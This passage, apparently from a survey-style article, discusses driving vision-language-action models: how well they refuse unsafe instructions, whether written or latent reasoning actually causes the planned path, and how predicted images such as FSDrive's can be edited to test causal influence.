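Developers can train a model to refuse a typed instruction. SimLingo is trained to do this when the Dreamer flag is off, and *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) describes training a model both to follow safe navigation signals and to recognise signals that conflict with the scene. Such a model must compare the words with the images, so the images must be able to affect the action directly, which full mediation does not allow. A mistaken sentence in the model's own reasoning is harder to catch, because the network that would have to reject it is often the one that wrote it from the images.

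Refusing isn't enough either, since the car still has to do something. You et al. tested six situations where the literal request was unsafe or impossible. The six main models successfully refused in three trials in total, and they completed a safe alternative in none of the 24 trials that called for one.

### Reasoning in vectors and images

Some researchers have responded to the limits of text by using something other than words as the intermediate step. Tang and colleagues sort 130 driving methods by the form of that step. Besides language, their categories include latent reasoning, which uses lists of numbers that people can't read directly, and visual reasoning, which uses representations such as predicted images, object masks and maps of occupied space. Methods in a fourth category rely on outside help, such as retrieved memories or messages from other cars.

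OneVL uses latent reasoning, replacing the written trace with six internal positions, four for visual and two for language information. According to the survey, it scored 88.84 on NAVSIM in 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 in 6.58 seconds, so the main benefit is speed. Wagner and colleagues found that removing OneVL's reasoning tokens barely changed its score on rare scenes, so the latent positions may not matter much for the driving.

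If such a model also produces an explanation, the explanation comes from the latent vectors $h$ and doesn't feed into the path:

```
o ───► h ───► a
       │
       └────► z
```

The text $z$ then again describes the path without causing it. As with other outputs that share features, the sentence about the truck may be plausible while the path depends on some other part of $h$. A researcher can test this by altering $h$ and checking whether the sentence and the path change together, but must first find which change to $h$ corresponds to "left" instead of "right".

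Predicted images are easier to inspect. FSDrive, another method in the survey, predicts a representation of the future scene before it plans, and had an average displacement error of 0.28 metres on nuScenes. Unlike the phrase "nudge right", a predicted image can show how much room is beside the truck. An engineer could edit the image, for example by moving the truck half a metre, and measure whether the path shifts by a similar amount.

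Tang and colleagues caution that a realistic prediction isn't necessarily useful for planning, and that the key question is whether predicted futures causally improve decisions. Even a prediction that does determine the path explains less than a sentence of reasoning is supposed to. It can show the truck on the left and the car passing on the right, but not whether the car moved over because of the truck, the lane markings or its own drift.
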